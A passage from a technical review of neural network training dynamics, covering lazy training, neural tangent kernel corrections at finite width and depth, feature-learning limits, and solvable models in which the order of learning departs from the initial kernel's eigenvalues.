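Chizat and colleagues proved the general version for any smooth model, neural network or not, whose output starts at zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by order $1/\alpha$, and the outputs stay within order $1/\alpha$ of those of the linearised model, which keeps only the first-order dependence on the weights and so has a fixed kernel. The constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with the training time. For the squared loss, they grow only as the square of the number of steps, and if the model has enough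 weights to fit any targets on the data, a bound of order $1/\alpha$ holds for all time.

In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every starting weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$, which has the same effect as an output scale of $\lambda^q$. Large starting weights therefore also make training lazy, provided the initial output stays bounded.

So a finite network can be made arbitrarily lazy. In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment of this kind with 200 hidden neurons and a target computed by a three-neuron network. With an output scale of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons, while with a scale of 30 they hardly moved, though the loss still fell.

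Lazy training can reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs at values of $\alpha$ from 1 to $10^7$. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ rose, then levelled off. In a second experiment with widened networks, the lazy VGG-11 classified 61.7% of test images correctly and the ordinary one 89.7%. For a ResNet (a network with skip connections), the figures were 56.7% and 91.0%. The lazy networks also did badly on the training images, at 61.0% and 55.0%, even though a linear model with that many weights should fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning the fixed kernel's eigenvalues are so spread out that the slow modes barely move in the time available. Part of the gap may come from the architecture, since Arora and colleagues had reached 77.4% with a fixed kernel from a network designed to avoid this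 problem.

### Width

Consider one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x) = c(m)\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $c(m)$ is a constant that depends on the width. Suppose training moves every weight by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that helps. The $m$ contributions add up, and the output changes by roughly $m\,c(m)\,\delta$.

In the standard NTK scaling, $c(m)=1/\sqrt m$. To change the output by 1, each weight then has to move by only $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01 at a width of 10,000. With $c(m)=1/m$, each weight has to move by about 1 at any width. Chizat and colleagues' bound on the average of $\rho$ agrees with these estimates. Up to a constant, it is $1/\sqrt m + 1/(m\,c(m))$, which goes to zero as the width grows in the standard scaling but not when $c(m)=1/m$.

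The kernel changes even less than the weights do. It is an average over neurons, and in the standard scaling each neuron's term shifts by about $1/\sqrt m$. The sign of that shift depends on the sign of the neuron's random output weight, so the shifts largely cancel in the average, leaving a change of order $1/m$.

*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) derives this order for deep networks trained by gradient flow or stochastic gradient descent. The derivation assumes a conjecture about how certain averages shrink with width. Dyer and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for linear networks, for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth nonlinearity, and for ReLU networks when all the inputs coincide. They tested it numerically in other cases. One of the averages determines the kernel's mean rate of change at the start of training, and it should shrink as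 $m^{-1}$. In networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the fitted exponents were $-0.98$ for linear, $-1.03$ for ReLU and $-1.01$ for tanh activations.

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, studied deep fully connected networks of width $m$ with smooth activations. They proved that, with high probability, the kernel's entries change at a rate of at most order $(1+t)/m$, ignoring logarithms. The bound holds for training times $t$ up to a little less than $\sqrt m$, on data in which every small set of inputs is linearly independent.

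They also bounded the difference between a finite network's kernel before training and the infinite-width kernel. This difference comes from the random starting weights and is of order $1/\sqrt m$. In a wide network, it is much larger than the kernel's movement during training. At a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, the difference is 1% and the movement is 0.01%. A forecast of the order of learning in a wide network should therefore use the eigendecomposition of that network's own initial kernel, because the infinite-width formula adds a larger error than treating the kernel as fixed does.

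How far the kernel can move also depends on training time. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes about $1/\lambda$ to learn, and over that time Huang and Yau's rate allows the kernel to change by up to order $1/(\lambda^2 m)$. The same network may therefore be lazy for its leading modes but not for its slowest ones.

Depth works against width. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected ReLU networks of depth $D$, width $m$ and input dimension $p$. They looked at the kernel's diagonal entries $K(x,x)$ at the start of training and proved, up to constant factors, that

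$$\frac{\mathbb E[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]^2}\simeq e^{5D/m},\qquad \frac{\mathbb E[\Delta K(x,x)]}{\mathbb E[K(x,x)]}\simeq \frac{D^2}{m\,p}\,e^{5D/m}.$$

The second ratio is the kernel's relative change after one gradient step on the input $x$, per unit of learning rate. At fixed depth it shrinks as $1/m$, as in the other results. But if depth and width grow together, the initial kernel stays random however large the network becomes. If the input dimension also grows in proportion, the first step changes the kernel by an amount comparable to its size. Very deep networks are hard to train when $D/m$ is not small. Hanin and Nica conjecture that there is a usable range where $D/m$ is small but not zero and the kernel adapts weakly to the data.

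Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) computed the finite-width corrections explicitly in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. They found that first-order corrections match the statistics of randomly sampled networks from a width of about 20. They also proved that ReLU networks have no finite-width correction on the kernel's diagonal. Hanin and Nica's exact formula for the average of $K(x,x)$ likewise does not contain the width.

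### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

An infinitely wide network can learn features if its scaling is right, and the output scale can make a finite network lazy. The common summary "infinite networks are kernels, finite networks learn features" is therefore wrong about both.

Halverson finds the right scaling by counting powers of the width $m$. Dividing the NTK-scaled output by a further factor $m^r$ and multiplying the learning rate by $m^{2r}$ keeps the output changing at a finite speed, while the inputs to the hidden neurons change at a speed proportional to $m^{\,r-1/2}$. At $r=0$, the NTK case, this speed goes to zero as the width grows. At $r=\tfrac12$ it doesn't depend on the width, so the hidden features move by a finite amount even in an infinitely wide network. For one hidden layer, the total factor in front of the sum over neurons is then $1/m$, the mean-field scaling.

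*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classifies ways to scale a network's weights and learning rate with its width $m$. Each layer $l$ has a multiplier $m^{-a_l}$ and starting weights with standard deviation $m^{-b_l}$, and the learning rate is proportional to $m^{-c}$. Some choices of exponents are unstable, because the activations or outputs blow up as the width grows. Others are trivial, because the function does not change in any finite number of steps. Every remaining choice has an infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu proved that in this limit either the last hidden layer's representation of the inputs changes during training or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

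The default scaling in common software leads to the kernel regime, because it is stable only if the learning rate shrinks as $1/m$. Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization (µP), which lets every layer change as much as stability permits. For one hidden layer, µP reduces to the mean-field scaling.

They computed the µP limit for two tasks that depend on learned representations. These were Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it, and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinitely wide feature-learning network beat the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks' performance approached the infinite network's as they widened. Wider networks therefore learned features better on these tasks, the opposite of what the shorthand implies.

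The dichotomy applies only at infinite width and when the number of training steps does not grow with the width. Yang and Hu mention earlier work in which a large learning rate pushes a network out of the kernel regime after a time proportional to the logarithm of the width, and their theorem does not rule this out. The dichotomy also does not divide real networks into two classes. A finite network's kernel can change by 5% or by 500%, so researchers measure the change during training.

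### Why the initial kernel does not determine the later one

Suppose a network is not lazy. Could we still calculate how its kernel will change from the kernel and the residual at the start? The chain rule gives the kernel's rate of change:

$$\frac{dK(x,x')}{dt} = -\sum_j K_3(x,x',x_j)\,e_j,\qquad K_3(x,x',x'')=\nabla_\theta K(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'').$$

The kernel contains first derivatives of the network, so its gradient, and therefore $K_3$, contains second derivatives. $K_3$ also changes during training, at a rate set by a kernel $K_4$ that contains third derivatives, and so on. Huang and Yau call this infinite system the neural tangent hierarchy. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty the closure problem, because the equations for the residual and the kernel depend on a further unknown,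 $K_3$.

Two copies of the neuron with three weights illustrate this obstacle. The first copy has all its weights at 1 and targets of 4 and 2. The second has the same weights except for an output weight of $-1$, and its targets are 2 and 0. Both start with the kernel $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the residual $(-3,-1)$, so the eigendecomposition gives the same prediction for both. But the trace of the first kernel initially grows from 4 at a rate of 24, while the trace of the second shrinks from 4 at the same rate. To fit the targets, the second neuron's output weight must rise from $-1$ through zero. The kernel's smaller eigenvalue is the square of that weight, so one of the two modes momentarily stops learning when the weight reaches zero.

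Every theory of a moving kernel has to get round this somehow. Lazy training does so by making $K_3$ negligible. In a wide but finite network, the next simplest option is to cut the hierarchy off at a higher level. In the standard scaling, kernels further up the hierarchy are smaller. To get the kernel's average change to order $1/m$, Dyer and Gur-Ari show that it is enough to drop everything from $K_5$ upwards:

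$$K(t)-K(0)\approx-\int_0^t\!\sum_j K_3(\cdot,\cdot,x_j)\,e_j(s)\,ds+\int_0^t\!\!\int_0^s\!\sum_{j,k}K_4(\cdot,\cdot,x_j,x_k)\,e_k(r)\,e_j(s)\,dr\,ds .$$

$K_3$ and $K_4$ are fixed at their initial values, and $e(s)$ is the residual that the fixed kernel would have produced. Everything on the right-hand side can in principle be computed before training, but $K_4$ has one entry for every 4-tuple of inputs, or $10^{12}$ entries for a thousand data points. Huang and Yau proved that keeping more levels makes the approximation more accurate, again for a limited training time. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, found that the leading correction can break down when feature learning is strong. A truncated hierarchy also cannot describe an infinitely wide network, because Yang and Hu's dichotomy rules out a limit between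 a fixed kernel and full feature learning.

### Mean-field equations

Bordelon and Pehlevan close the system of equations without truncating it. They take the width to infinity in the scaling that allows feature learning. The parameter $\gamma_0$, which acts as the inverse of the output scale, controls the strength of feature learning. The kernel is fixed at $\gamma_0=0$, and the equations reproduce Yang and Hu's limit at $\gamma_0=1$.

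At infinite width, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so any average over them stops depending on the particular random start. The kernel is such an average. For one hidden layer with activation $\phi$ and the squared loss, a typical neuron has an input $h_\mu$ for each data point $\mu$ and an output weight $z$, and they obey

$$h_\mu(t)=u_\mu-\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha e_\alpha(s)\,K^x_{\mu\alpha}\,z(s)\,\phi'(h_\alpha(s))\,ds,$$

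$$z(t)=r-\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha e_\alpha(s)\,\phi(h_\alpha(s))\,ds.$$

Here $K^x_{\mu\alpha}$ is the inner product of inputs $\mu$ and $\alpha$ divided by the input dimension, and $u$ and $r$ are the neuron's Gaussian starting values. The kernel is the average, over all such neurons, of

$$\phi(h_\mu)\,\phi(h_\alpha)+K^x_{\mu\alpha}\,z^2\,\phi'(h_\mu)\,\phi'(h_\alpha),$$

which has the same form as the kernel of the single neuron with three weights. The residual then follows $de/dt=-K(t)e$ as always.

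The neurons depend on the residual, the residual depends on the kernel, and the kernel depends on the neurons, so all three must be solved for together. Bordelon and Pehlevan do this by iteration. They guess the kernels, sample a population of neurons that obeys the equations, recompute the kernels from the sample and repeat. Deeper networks also need kernels that compare hidden activations at different times, so the calculation has to track the whole training history. It does, however, avoid an infinite hierarchy of derivatives.

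The integrals vanish at $t=0$, so the initial kernel does not depend on $\gamma_0$. Two infinitely wide networks can therefore start with the same eigenmodes and eigenvalues, even if only one network keeps them throughout training. We cannot tell from the initial eigendecomposition which network will do so. The later kernel also depends on the residual, and hence on the target, so in the feature-learning regime the target affects how fast each mode is learned.

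The theory assumes that the number of data points and the training time stay fixed while the width grows. Bordelon and Pehlevan report that its solutions matched trained networks across a range of widths, depths and values of $\gamma_0$. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR images and found that, with the strength of feature learning held fixed, the loss and the kernel evolved in the same way across widths.

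### Adaptive kernels

For the function a network ends up with, as opposed to the path it took, there is a simpler description. Suppose that training penalises large output weights with strength $\delta$ and runs until nothing changes. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output weights exactly balances the penalty. If $\Phi$ is the kernel formed by the final hidden activations, and $\Phi(x)$ lists its values between $x$ and the training inputs, rearranging the balance gives

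$$f(x)=\Phi(x)^\top(\Phi+\delta I)^{-1}y .$$

This is kernel ridge regression with the same formula as for a fixed kernel, except that $\Phi$ has adapted to the data. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive such predictors from infinitely wide networks that learn features.

An adaptive kernel lets researchers study a feature-learning network with the tools of kernel regression. But it cannot predict the order of learning, because the formula contains the kernel from the end of training. Finding the kernel at earlier times still requires the equations of motion.

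### Noise and smooth directions

Zhang and colleagues ask which kernels training tends to favour, without trying to calculate the kernel's path. Their answer depends on noise.

They keep the residual and the kernel as the variables and treat everything else about the weights statistically. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function. Moving the function in some directions leaves plenty of settings available, while moving it in others leaves few. A matrix $B$ records this, with a small eigenvalue for a direction in which the number of available settings falls off slowly. Random noise in training makes the network wander among the settings, and Zhang and colleagues derive a quantity, analogous to a free energy in physics, that this wandering tends to lower. If the kernel's eigenvalues stay fixed and only its eigenvectors can turn, the part that matters is

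$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\log\det(I+KB),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise.

Suppose the kernel has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and $B$ has eigenvalues 0.1 and 1. If the kernel's larger eigenvalue is in the direction where $B$ is small, the determinant is $(1+3\times0.1)(1+1\times1)=2.6$. If it is in the direction where $B$ is large, the determinant is $(1+3\times1)(1+1\times0.1)=4.4$. Noise therefore favours the first arrangement, in which the network learns fastest in the directions that many weight settings can produce. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any eigenvalues, the determinant is smallest when the kernel's larger eigenvalues are paired with the smaller eigenvalues of $B$.

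For ReLU networks, they argue that these are the smooth directions. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, so a rapidly wiggling change requires many creases to move together, and few weight settings produce that. For inputs spread evenly along a line, the penalty on a wave grows as the fourth power of its frequency. They predict that noise turns the kernel so that its large eigenvalues belong to smooth functions, and that noise continues to do so while the network learns features.

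The argument needs several assumptions:

- The noise must be equally strong in every direction of function space. Training on fresh examples with large random errors in the targets comes close to this, but the noise from ordinary small batches does not.
- The fluctuations must settle faster than the kernel and the residual change, or the result does not describe the path of training.
- The learning rate and the state of the optimiser must stay constant, which excludes learning-rate schedules and Adam.
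- The creases must behave like a large collection of weakly dependent random parts.

Even then, this is only one of several effects on the kernel. Another term in the same free energy pushes the kernel towards the remaining residual, whether or not that residual is smooth, and the architecture may prevent the kernel from turning the way either term pushes it.

The theory's distinctive prediction is that the pull towards smooth directions grows with the noise and disappears without it. Learning smooth functions first would not confirm the theory, since fixed kernels also do this without noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest training networks with and without noise to the same loss and comparing how well their kernels line up with the smooth directions.

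## Solvable models that learn in a different order from the initial eigenvalues

The one-neuron example showed that a kernel can change during training without changing the predicted order of learning. To find out whether a changing kernel can also change that order, we need a model whose kernel changes and whose training we can solve exactly, and four weights are enough for this.

### Two modes that change places

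The model has two weights for each of two input coordinates:

$$f(x)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2 .$$

The coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and the target is $s_1x_1+s_2x_2$. The network's current coefficient on $x_i$ is $u_i=a_ib_i$. The squared loss, averaged over inputs, is $\tfrac12\sum_i(u_i-s_i)^2$.

The derivative of the output is $b_ix_i$ with respect to $a_i$, and $a_ix_i$ with respect to $b_i$. The NTK is therefore

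$$K(x,x')=\sum_i (a_i^2+b_i^2)\,x_ix_i',$$

and its eigenfunctions are $x_1$ and $x_2$, with eigenvalues $a_i^2+b_i^2$. Suppose that $a_i=b_i>0$ at the start. The two weights then have equal gradients and stay equal, so the eigenvalue of mode $i$ is $2u_i$ throughout training. The residual equation becomes

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=2u_i\,(s_i-u_i).$$

Freezing the kernel means holding the first $u_i$ on the right-hand side at its starting value. In the real network that factor grows, so each coefficient speeds up its own learning.

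Take $s=(3,1)$ and start from $u=(0.001,\,0.004)$. The initial eigenvalues are 0.002 and 0.008. With the kernel frozen at those values, the second coefficient reaches half of its target at time 86 and the first at time 346. The real equation has the solution

$$u(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{u(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st}},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u(0)}-1\right),$$

which gives half-times of 1.33 for the first mode and 2.76 for the second. So the initial kernel predicts the wrong order, and its times are too long by a factor of 31 for one mode and 260 for the other.

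| Time | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Eigenvalue of $x_1$ | Eigenvalue of $x_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 4.99 |
| 0.35 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 4.97 |
| 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.055 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 1.57 |
| 2.76 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The eigenvalues cross at time 0.35, when the loss has fallen by only half a percent. The eigenfunctions stay fixed, so the initial eigendecomposition predicts the wrong learning order only because the eigenvalues change.

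The trained kernel's eigenvalues, 6 and 2, are in the right order, but they are just twice the target coefficients. A kernel frozen at those values would also give the wrong half-times, 0.12 and 0.35.

The initial eigenvalues predict the wrong order because they hardly affect the speed of learning. While $u$ is small, it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, which depends only on the target. The starting value affects the learning time only logarithmically. To tie with the first mode, the second would have to start at 0.065, which is 65 times the first mode's starting value. If the first mode started at one millionth, the second would have to start about 6,900 times as high. So as the starting weights shrink, any fixed ratio between the initial eigenvalues eventually stops affecting which mode is learned first. If the two modes start equal, the initial kernel predicts a tie, but the network still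 learns the mode with the larger coefficient first.

### Linear networks with more than one output

The equation for $u$ comes from a much more general model. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied networks without nonlinearities, such as $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. These networks are linear in the input but not in the weights, the reverse of a network with a fixed kernel.

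With several outputs, the target enters training through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over the inputs with a pattern over the outputs and has a strength $s$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, and the starting weights already line up with these patterns, the modes do not interact. The learned strength $u$ of each mode follows $du/dt=2u(s-u)$, and the time it takes to go from $u_0$ to $u_f$ is

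$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u_f\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u_f)} .$$

Up to a logarithmic factor, a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength. A mode that starts small stays on a plateau and then rises quickly. Saxe and colleagues saw similar plateaus and rapid transitions in simulations of nonlinear networks. Later work, which Simon and colleagues review, found that smaller initial weights, greater depth and noisier gradients increase a network's tendency to learn the strong modes first.

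Without the condition on the variances, a network may not start with the mode that would lower the loss most. If $x_i$ has variance $\gamma_i$, mode $i$ has an early growth rate of $2\gamma_is_i$ and accounts for $\tfrac12\gamma_is_i^2$ of the loss. If $x_2$ in the two-mode model had variance 4, the second mode would be half-learned at time 0.69, before the first, even though it accounts for 2 units of loss and the first for 4.5.

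In the two-mode model, the eigenvalues changed order before the loss had fallen much. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) describe a related phenomenon, silent alignment, in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They analysed linear networks with one hidden layer, one output, small starting weights and whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variances). During the first plateau, the kernel's eigenvectors turn towards the target direction while the loss barely falls. After that, only the kernel's overall size changes.

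This explains why a trained kernel can reproduce the network's function. If $K(t)=g(t)K_\infty$ for some growing number $g(t)$, the residual equation has the solution

$$e(t)=\exp\!\Big(-K_\infty\!\int_0^t g(s)\,ds\Big)\,e(0),$$

so the network ends at the function that kernel regression with $K_\infty$ would give. Atanasov and colleagues found this to be accurate for a large class of networks, with an error that depends on the starting scale. But $K_\infty$ contains the target direction, so we cannot compute it from the initial weights alone. The two-mode model doesn't satisfy the condition either. The ratio of its eigenvalues climbs from 0.25 to about 29 near time 1.5, then falls back to 3.

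Learning in stages also depends on the architecture. The two-mode model gives each input its own pair of weights, whereas a fully connected linear network would learn the same target, $3x_1+x_2$, in a single stage. Because that network has one output, its correlation matrix is the vector $(3,1)$, which has one mode of strength $\sqrt{10}$, so both coefficients grow together in a ratio of 3 to 1.

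Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended this to deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh. Their target is a sum of several nonlinear features, each depending on one direction of the input. When the weights are small, the neurons operate in their nearly linear range, and the network responds only to the vector $\mathbb E[yx]$, the average product of target and input. All the features leave the first plateau together, in proportions that the target and the input covariance fix in advance. If $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at normal size, the length of the plateau grows as

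- a constant for $r=1$,
- $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$,
- $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$,

in each case divided by the length of $\mathbb E[yx]$. The total depth affects only the constants. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the wait with two small layers and multiplies it by 100 with four. The result covers only the first escape, and it requires $\mathbb E[yx]$ to be nonzero. The network may still learn the nonlinear parts of the target one at a time afterwards.

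### What happens on each plateau

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues developed a procedure that predicts the timing and size of each drop in the loss during this staged learning, for networks with one hidden layer and small starting weights. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still go down.

On the first plateau, every neuron is *dormant*, meaning its weights are so small that it contributes almost nothing to the output. The neurons therefore do not affect one another, and each one's weights change only according to its *utility*, the average over inputs of the neuron's output times the error (the target minus the current output). Gradient flow changes the direction of a small neuron's weights much faster than their size, so the neuron first turns toward a direction with high utility and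 then grows at a rate set by that utility.

The first drop comes when one neuron's accumulated utility reaches a threshold that depends on its starting size. That neuron becomes *active*, and the active neurons lower the loss as far as they can while the dormant ones stay near zero. The remaining error defines a new utility for the dormant neurons, and the next plateau begins. The procedure ends when no dormant neurons are left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

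In the two-mode model, a "neuron" is the pair $(a_i,b_i)$, and its size is $\sqrt{a_i^2+b_i^2}$. Its greatest utility at unit size is $s_i/2$, and its size grows as $e^{s_it}$. In the procedure, a neuron becomes active when its size reaches 1, so the two jumps come at times 1.04 and 2.41, somewhat before the half-times of 1.33 and 2.76. The predicted loss falls from 5 to 0.5 at the first jump and to 0 at the second. These predictions become exact only as the starting weights shrink to zero.

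Recomputing the utility after each drop matters when the inputs are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation 0.5 and the target is still $3x_1+x_2$. At the start, the gradient pushes the first coefficient up with strength 3.5 and the second with strength 2.5, because each input is also correlated with the other's contribution to the target. The first mode activates and settles at 3.5, above its true value of 3. The push on the second coefficient is then only 0.75, so estimating the second mode's learning time from the initial gradient would give a time that is far too short.

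Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure converges to gradient flow as the starting weights go to zero for diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own product of weights. Whether it does so in general is an open question. For a simplified transformer with only linear attention layers, trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, the procedure recovers an earlier result that the network learns the principal components of the inputs one by one, starting with the one with the largest variance.

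### Frequencies in modular addition

The procedure also predicts an order of learning for modular addition, a nonlinear problem. This is addition on a clock with $p$ hours, so 15 + 8 is 3 when $p=20$. Kunin and colleagues encode the number $a$ as a fixed list of $p$ values, the template, shifted cyclically by $a$ places. The network must output the template shifted by $a+b$ places. Its neurons square their input, and it trains on all $p^2$ pairs $(a,b)$.

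Any template is a sum of waves, and $|\hat x[k]|$ is the size of its component at frequency $k$. Kunin and colleagues proved that the utility of a dormant neuron is greatest when its weights form waves at the frequency with the largest $|\hat x[k]|$, with phases that satisfy one matching condition. The utility has no other local maxima, so nearly every neuron ends up tuned to that frequency if it has time to turn. Once at least six suitable neurons activate, they can fit that frequency completely. The frequency then no longer contributes to the utility, and the remaining dormant neurons turn to the one with the next largest $|\hat x[k]|$. The network therefore learns frequencies in decreasing order of $|\hat x[k]|$.

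They tested this with $p=20$, 18 neurons and a template made of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies in that order, and a numerical run of the procedure tracked the training closely. The predicted loss levels are 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0. The lowest frequency also had the largest coefficient, so this experiment alone cannot distinguish the rule from a general preference for low frequencies. The theorem does distinguish them, because frequency itself does not appear in the formula for the maximum utility.

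The initial kernel would rank the frequencies in the same order, but with different timing. For many neurons with independent Gaussian starting weights, the kernel depends on the squared overlap between encoded inputs, and its eigenvalue for the part of the target at frequency $k$ is proportional to $|\hat x[k]|^4$. With a fixed kernel, the three learning times would be in the ratio 1 : 16 : 256. The alternating procedure gives lower bounds on the jump times that grow as $1/|\hat x[k]|^3$, or 1 : 8 : 64. These bounds rely on the simplifying assumptions that neurons turn to their best direction at once and that a whole group activates together.

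Kunin and colleagues point out that loss curves in practice do not always have visible steps, so the procedure may apply only in some regimes. They mention that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps.

### Staircase functions

In modular addition, learning one frequency neither helps nor hinders the next. For other targets, an easy part can make a hard part learnable.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions of $n$ inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs, such as $x_1$ or $x_2x_5$, each with a coefficient. Their main example is

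$$S_k(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_k .$$

A function has the *staircase property* if its nonzero coefficients are neither very large nor very small, and if each term with two or more inputs can be turned into another term of the function by removing one input. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ has the property, but $x_1+x_2x_3$ does not, because neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ appears on its own.

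Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer ReLU network with skip connections and width 40 separately on two targets with 30 inputs. It learned $S_{10}$ to a vanishing error, but with the same settings it made no real progress on the single product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. While learning $S_{10}$, its coefficients on the ten products rose in order of degree, ending with the product that it could not learn alone.

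A fixed kernel cannot produce this difference, because adding $x_1$ to the target doesn't change the rate at which the kernel learns each eigenmode. The ten-way product is hard for a fixed kernel to learn for much the same reason as parity. Any kernel that depends only on lengths and angles gives all 30,045,015 products of ten inputs the same eigenvalue, which is at most about a thirty-millionth of the average of $K(x,x)$.

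An easy term in the target can help a network learn a harder one. Suppose a neuron squares $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so its output contains $2w_1w_2\,x_1x_2$. If the target is $x_1x_2$ alone, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both stay small for a long time. If the target also contains $x_1$, training increases $w_1$ straight away, which strengthens the gradient for $w_2$. In a deep network, a neuron in a later layer can combine an already learned feature such as $x_1x_2$ with one more input.

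Abbe and colleagues proved that a network can learn any staircase function with a modest number of terms in polynomial time from polynomially many samples. Their proof covers a network with squaring neurons and random sparse connections, trained one layer and one neuron at a time. The evidence for ordinary training of a standard network is experimental. They also conjecture that such networks cannot learn a long staircase by gradient descent if its lower steps are removed.

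### The feature ODE

None of the models so far gives learning times for nonlinear targets on inputs whose directions have unequal variances, as real data have. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, propose a small set of equations for this case. (An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and a shallow MLP is a fully connected network with one hidden layer.)

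A simpler model, $f(x)=\langle B,\psi(Ax)\rangle$, replaces the network. The matrix $A$ stretches the input, $\psi$ lists all products of the stretched coordinates, and $B$ holds the weight on each product. With $A$ fixed, this would be ordinary kernel regression on polynomials, but training also changes $A$, so the kernel can adapt.

The inputs are Gaussian with $d$ independent coordinates of small variance, and the target is a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients $v_\alpha$, in the notation of the Hermite formula of Karkada and colleagues. For targets with few terms, training reduces to one number $a_i$ per coordinate and one number $b_\alpha$ per term, which follow gradient flow on

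$$L=\frac12\sum_\alpha\Big(v_\alpha-\tilde c_\alpha\,b_\alpha\prod_i a_i^{\alpha_i}\Big)^2,\qquad \tilde c_\alpha=\sqrt{c_{|\alpha|}}\,\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i/2}.$$

So $\tilde c_\alpha^2$ is the eigenvalue that the Hermite formula gives. Each $a_i$ starts at $a_0=1/\sqrt d$ and each $b_\alpha$ at zero.

For a single linear term, this is the two-mode model's equation for one mode with an extra factor of $\tilde c$. The product $z_iz_j$ shows how the time depends on the kernel. The quantities $a_i^2-b^2$ and $a_j^2-b^2$ do not change under gradient flow, so both $a$'s equal $\sqrt{b^2+a_0^2}$. While the network is still on its plateau, the error is close to 1 and

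$$\frac{db}{dt}\approx\tilde c\,(b^2+a_0^2).$$

Integrating from $b=0$ until $b$ becomes large gives a time of $\pi/(2a_0\tilde c)$. For the pure quadratic $h_2(z_i)$, the conserved quantity is $a_i^2-2b^2$, which replaces $b^2$ by $2b^2$ on the right. The learning times for targets with coefficient 1 are:

| Target | Learning time |
|---|---|
| $z_i$ | $\frac{1}{\tilde c}\ln\frac{2}{a_0\sqrt{\tilde c}}$ |
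| $h_2(z_i)$ | $\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt2\,a_0\tilde c}$ |
| $z_iz_j$ | $\frac{\pi}{2\,a_0\tilde c}$ |

At equal eigenvalues, the network learns the pure quadratic faster than the mixed one by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The single weight $a_i$ appears twice in the pure term, so growing it increases both factors. For degree $\ell$, the same integral gives a factor of $\sqrt\ell$ between a pure power and a product of $\ell$ different coordinates.

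### When the order survives and when it does not

Since $b$ starts at zero, only the gradient with respect to $b$ contributes to the model's initial kernel, whose eigenvalue for a term of degree $\ell$ is $\lambda=\tilde c^2a_0^{2\ell}$. Within one degree, $\tilde c$ is proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$, so the formulas above give a learning time proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, compared with $1/\lambda$ under a fixed kernel. The feature-learning model therefore learns terms of the same degree in the same order as the fixed kernel, but their learning times differ by a smaller factor. For example, if one quadratic has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another, a fixed kernel takes 100 times as long to learn it, while the feature-learning model takes about 10 times as long.

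The law also holds approximately across degrees. Substituting $\lambda$ into the formulas for degree 2 and above gives

$$\tau\approx C\,\frac{a_0}{\sqrt\lambda},$$

where $C$ depends only on the shape of the term. It is 1.11 or 1.57 for quadratics, and between 0.58 and 1 for cubics. For linear terms, a logarithm takes the place of $C$.

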